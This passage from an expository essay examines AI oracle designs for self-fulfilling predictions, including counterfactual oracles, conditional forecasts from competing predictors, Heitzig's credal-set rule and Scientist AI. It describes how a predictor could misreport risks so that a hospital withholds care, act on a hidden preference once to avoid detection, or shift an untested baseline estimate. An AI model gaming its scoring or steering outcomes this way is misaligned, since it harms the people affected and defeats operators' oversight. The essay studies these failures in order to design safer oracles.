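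Nina has all three marks, though not perfectly. She knows she could order either flavour, and she would change her order if the raspberry turned out to be stale, but her choices over a whole summer probably wouldn't fit a single ranking. Ngo thinks people often fail to do what they judge best because they don't expect to do it. A runner may be convinced that she should train but predict from long habit that she won't. On Ngo's account, she has to change her view of what sort of person she is before the better choice is fully open to her.

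## Ways to take the choice away from the predictor

Designers who don't want a predictor to make decisions can try to leave it no choices to make. Most proposals for doing this aim to stop a forecast from influencing the people who read it. The A-or-B question is a harder test for these proposals, because the forecast determines its target even if nobody reads it.

### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

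*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed the *counterfactual oracle*, which can earn a reward only for answers that nobody reads. A random draw occasionally hides an answer from everyone, and an automatic system later scores it against the outcome. If the answer is not hidden, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then read what it wrote. The oracle gains nothing by influencing readers, so its best answer is a prediction of what would happen if nobody read it.

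They trained a small neural network this way to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to the sum of 70% of its original value and 60% of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6, the correct hidden forecast is 6, but publishing it raises the profit to 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 would still be correct after publication. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. Heitzig objects to such designs because someone who reads the answer is no longer in the world it describes.

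Hiding the answer doesn't help with the A-or-B question. If the oracle answers A and nobody reads it, its answer was still A, so the automatic system marks it correct. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that an unread answer can't affect the target, which is false here because the target is the answer itself.

A detail of the scoring formula can break the tie. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that adding F² to the score −(F − o)², where F is the outcome and o the forecast, leaves the best forecast unchanged because the oracle has no influence over F. On a self-predicting question, the oracle does influence F. If F is 1 for A and 0 for B, the original score averages −o(1 − o), which is highest at both o = 0 and o = 1. With F² added, the average is o², which is highest only at o = 1. An operator who added F² for convenience would therefore have picked A without knowing it.

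*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the hiding happens only in the imagined world the oracle uses for planning. The imagined oracle still gives an answer, so the tie remains.

The design has trouble with ordinary questions too if people can get a forecast elsewhere. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn operators not to ask a second oracle the same question after the first one's answer is hidden. Hudson and Treutlein expect that operators would do so anyway, perhaps by rewording the question. They also imagine two companies each asking a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what will happen if nobody reads its own forecast but people do read the other's. Its best forecast is therefore f(p), where p is the other oracle's forecast, and the two forecasts can agree only at a fixed point of f.

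### Asking about a world without the predictor

Operators could instead ask about text that already exists, or about an imagined world that doesn't contain the predictor. Hubinger and colleagues prefer worlds without any powerful AI, since a similar system might give the same answer as the predictor. In such a world, the "you" in "What will you answer?" refers to nobody, so the operators have to substitute another question, such as what an office clerk would answer. If 60% of clerks would say A, the right forecast is 0.6, but it describes the clerks rather than the predictor.

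Hudson and Treutlein describe several difficulties with asking an oracle to forecast a world without oracles. People in that world would want an oracle and might build one, so oracles have to be impossible there. That makes the world so different from ours that some forecasts about it would no longer be useful. The oracle might still produce good safety research, for example, but not good policies for delaying advanced AI. It is also unclear what counts as an oracle, since trading programs and even human investors can make self-fulfilling predictions. Developers also can't observe outcomes in a world without oracles, so they have no outcomes to train the predictor on, and it might drift towards imagining worlds that are easy to predict.

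### Ignoring one's own influence

A consequence-blind predictor would ignore its own effect on the world, but training on historical data can't select for one. The predictor's forecasts never influenced those past events, so a consequence-blind predictor and one that chooses forecasts to maximise its score would get the same loss. They would behave differently only in use, when their forecasts can affect what happens.

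A predictor that ignores its own influence on a share price can still forecast b, the chance of a rise without that influence. In the A-or-B question it has nothing left to forecast, because its influence and the target are the same thing. Hudson and Treutlein discuss two ways a predictor could ignore its influence, and neither provides an answer by itself.

In one case, the predictor models the machine it runs on but doesn't identify that machine as itself, like Maxwell's dualist predictor. It may then model copies of itself within copies, and its answer to the A-or-B question depends on where this process happens to stop.

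In the other approach, the designers replace every reference to the predictor's output with a fixed forecast r, perhaps from a much simpler oracle. The predictor then reports f(r), a single, grounded value. If a share has f(p) = 0.5p + 0.2 and r is 0.8, the predictor reports 0.6, which is closer than r to the honest forecast of 0.4. On a self-predicting question, it reports r itself, so whoever chooses r chooses the answer. Hudson and Treutlein leave open how to choose r.

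### Conditional forecasts from competing predictors

A forecast usually affects the world because somebody reads it and acts. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, therefore has predictors forecast the outcome of each action the reader could take. In one example, a hospital is deciding whether to give extra care to a patient whose risk of death is 90% without it and 20% with it. Because each forecast specifies an action, how the hospital responds can't make the forecast wrong.

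A single predictor still has an incentive to misreport, because its forecasts can influence which action the hospital takes. Under the log score, an honest forecast has an expected loss of 0.33 if the patient gets no extra care and 0.50 if the patient does. By falsely forecasting that extra care would push the risk above 90%, the predictor can cause the hospital to withhold that care and so get the lower expected loss.

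Hudson proposes using at least two predictors and scoring each relative to the others. With two, each gets its own score minus the other's. Steering the hospital towards a more predictable outcome then helps both equally, so neither gains. In one version, the hospital also judges each action by the most favourable forecast any predictor gives for it. If one predictor claims a 95% risk with extra care and the other honestly reports 20%, the hospital provides the care, and the dishonest predictor ends up about 1.9 points behind on average. The main proof assumes that every predictor has access to the true probabilities, and Hudson tested the method only in a toy environment.

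Conditioning on the reader's action doesn't remove the predictor's choice when the question is about its own answer. f(p) = p still holds for "If we order paper, will your answer be A or B?", whether or not anyone orders paper. Hudson's proof doesn't apply here, since it requires a target that the forecasts can't change once the action is fixed.

Competition changes the incentives, though. Suppose a second predictor also forecasts the first one's answer, without seeing it. The first can be certain of its own answer and so has no loss, and it gains most when the second is wrong. The game is again Matching Pennies, so the first does best by being unpredictable and the second by forecasting 0.5, which leaves the first ahead by 0.69 on average. If the first is known to answer A 90% of the time, the second can forecast 0.9 and cut that average lead to 0.33.

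A lone predictor can act on a hidden preference without penalty, but this one would be penalized once its rival detected the pattern. However, the first predictor still picks the answer, and if it acts on its preference only once, on a question that matters, the rival has no pattern to learn from.

### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig tries to remove the predictor's choice of forecast without removing the forecast's influence on the outcome. When several forecasts would come true if reported, his oracle uses a fixed rule to compute a *credal set*, a set of probabilities, and reports that set.

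The rule uses all sets of probabilities, ordered by which sets contain which, with the empty set at the bottom and the whole range from 0 to 1 at the top. This ordering is a *complete lattice*, which means that every group of sets has a largest set contained in all of them and a smallest set that contains them all.

A report of "0 to 1" would always contain the true chance, so Heitzig requires the reported set to contain exactly those chances that could result if a reader acted on some part of it, including the empty part, which stands for getting no answer. To find such a set, the oracle takes a set, collects the chances that its parts would lead to, and repeats the step on the result. A larger set has more parts, so enlarging the input never removes anything from the output. For any operation like this on a complete lattice, the Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees a smallest fixed point,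 which the oracle reports.

Suppose a meeting goes ahead only if two people both come. Each comes independently with a probability equal to the announced chance of the meeting, so announcing p makes the chance p², and the only fixed points are 0 and 1. If the oracle announces nothing, each comes with probability 0.8, so the chance is 0.64. Suppose also that people who hear a range act on its midpoint, and that the oracle may report only unbroken ranges.

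1. The oracle starts from the empty set. Saying nothing leads to 0.64, so the range is 0.64 alone.
2. Announcing 0.64 leads to 0.41, so the range grows to 0.41–0.64.
3. Announcing 0.41 leads to 0.17, so it grows to 0.17–0.64.
4. The next lower ends are 0.03 and 0.0008, and they approach 0.

The oracle reports a range of 0 to 0.64. Someone who acts on this range uses its midpoint, 0.32, and produces a chance of 0.10, which is within the range. Acting on any narrower range within 0 to 0.64 also produces a chance between 0 and 0.64.

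Heitzig proves that this pattern holds under two conditions. First, the chance must vary continuously with a single forecast and never fall when the forecast rises. Second, announcing a range must lead to a chance between the lowest and highest that its individual values would produce. The reported range then runs from the baseline, the chance if no forecast is announced, to the fixed point that repeated correction from the baseline would reach.

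The report leaves out the other fixed point, even though both people would come if the meeting were announced as certain. Heitzig also offers an even-handed version that must include the baseline and every forecast that would come true. For the meeting, this version gives "0 to 1", a range too wide to be useful.

The oracle's report therefore depends heavily on the baseline. In the startup example, with fixed points at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, Heitzig sets the baseline at 0.4. If the founder and her investors acted on the midpoint of the reported range, the oracle would report 0.1 to 0.4. With a baseline of 0.85, it would report 0.85 to 0.9, even though they would respond to every forecast the same way.

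### The set for a self-predicting question

Under the same definitions, suppose f(p) = p and the baseline is a. The first step gives only a. Announcing a leads to a, and so does saying nothing, so the next step adds nothing and the oracle reports a. The result is the same whether or not the oracle is limited to reporting unbroken ranges.

For the A-or-B question, a is the chance that the target is A when the oracle gives no answer. No fact determines a, so someone has to set it. If the surrounding program records a missing answer as B, then a is 0 and the oracle reports that it will certainly answer B. If the program records a missing answer as A, the oracle reports that it will certainly answer A, and if the program tosses a coin, the oracle reports 0.5. Whoever sets the default therefore makes the choice for the oracle. Kripke's least fixed point leaves the truth-teller undecided, whereas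 Heitzig's can't be empty, because every self-consistent set has to contain the baseline.

If nobody sets a default, the predictor may end up making the choice again. In Heitzig's design, a neural network estimates what each possible report would lead to, including silence. He leaves open how to estimate this for reports the oracle doesn't make, since outcomes follow only the report it does make. If the oracle never stays silent, no outcome tests its estimate of a, and a network with a hidden preference could shift that estimate without losing accuracy. Operators could withhold some answers and train the network on what follows, but on the A-or-B question this would only teach it the program's default.

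The single value is also misleadingly precise. If b = 0.3 in the share-price formula and silence encourages buyers, making the baseline 0.5, the oracle reports 0.3 to 0.5 for any influence α below 1. Only at α = 1 would every forecast come true, yet there the oracle reports exactly 0.5. The even-handed version correctly reports "0 to 1", and anyone who needs a single answer then has to choose one themselves.

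### Where Scientist AI puts the choice

Bengio and colleagues call their design for a predictor without aims *Scientist AI*. It separates a Predictor, which developers train on a fixed dataset, from a Scaffold, ordinary code that queries the Predictor and selects what to release. The Scaffold can include a possible forecast in its query, such as "How likely is A if we release a forecast of 0.3?" On a self-predicting question, the correct answer is 0.3, and if the query specifies a forecast of 0.8 instead, the correct answer is 0.8. Each query has one correct answer, so the Predictor doesn't have to choose among self-consistent forecasts.

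The Scaffold must still choose which forecast to release. Bengio and colleagues require it to follow explicit criteria that people can audit. Some of their example criteria, such as how closely a forecast agrees with its own effects, can't separate A from B, but preferring the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm can. This criterion is an openly stated preference about outcomes, and it depends on the Predictor's own estimates. If these put the risk at 2.0% for A and 2.1% for B, an error of 0.2 percentage points could reverse the choice. Their safety argument covers harms that need many coordinated errors, but this reversal would need only one.

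Heitzig offers his rule as a criterion for this step. His network would be the Predictor, and the Scaffold would search for the smallest fixed point. Developers could train the network for accuracy alone, as long as the training signal doesn't pass back through the search. He acknowledges that his rule produces a set, while a Scaffold releases a single output.

Bengio and colleagues also work through a case in which any forecast within a range would be accurate once released. A marker moves one step left or right each turn, and its chance of moving right equals the released forecast, kept between 0.25 and 0.75. They consider a predictor that treats futures alike if its starting beliefs don't distinguish them. Left and right are mirror images here, so its forecasts of a right move at positions 3 and −3 must add up to 1, and its forecast at 0 must be 0.5. Such a predictor can't steer the marker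 to position 5 from both sides, though it could still steer it to 0. The result assumes that the starting beliefs are spread evenly over the possible forecasts. If they were concentrated on one self-consistent forecast, the same requirement would allow that forecast, and whoever set the starting beliefs would have chosen it.

### Abstaining, publishing a rule or tossing a coin

An operator who accepts that somebody or something must settle the A-or-B question has simpler options.

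| Method | Main cost | What settles the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | No forecast, and silence can have effects too | The default that follows silence |
| Publish a tie-break | People who know the rule can exploit it | The rule's author, then whoever words the question |
| Draw at random | Sometimes brings about the worse outcome | Chance, if the predictor can't affect the draw |
| Minimise predicted harm | Needs a definition of harm and good estimates | Whoever defines harm, and the predictor's estimates |

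Scientist AI can abstain, but because of danger rather than a tie. The Scaffold withholds a forecast if releasing it would make the predicted odds of a specified harm too much higher than withholding it would. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the cautious option, and say that cases where withholding is itself risky need separate analysis.

To abstain when there is a tie, the operator needs a way to detect it. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest asking an oracle only questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle speaks. A question about rain passes this test. The A-or-B question fails, because either letter is right if the oracle gives it and neither is right if the oracle stays silent. Another test checks the slope of the reaction function. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* notes that there is only one fixed point if the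 slope stays below some limit less than 1. The share-price formula with α = 0.99 would pass, so a careful operator would set the limit well below 1, which would exclude some questions that have one right answer. The predictor shouldn't apply either test itself, because choosing when to stay silent would give it a third option alongside A and B.

A published rule, such as "give the first option listed", takes almost no effort to apply, and anyone can check that the predictor followed it. But it lets the person who writes the question choose the answer. Someone who would profit from a bank run could list "run" first. If an outcome depended on twenty answers, that person could arrange all twenty questions to favour it, whereas twenty separate coin tosses would almost never all favour it.

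The drawback of a coin toss is that the stakes don't affect the choice. In the newspaper example, a forecast of either 0.1 or 0.9 for a bank run would prove accurate. Tossing a coin between them makes the average chance of a run 0.5, while always picking the lower forecast would keep it at 0.1.

It also matters whether the predictor or a separate program tosses the coin. The predictor could make the random choice itself by forecasting 0.5 and sampling its answer, but training that rewards its score would push it towards certainty, and the maximum-entropy rule wouldn't reliably keep its forecast at 0.5. If a separate program tosses the coin first, gives the predictor the result and prints that letter as the predictor's answer, the predictor can forecast the letter with certainty. The question is then grounded, because the coin determines its answer.
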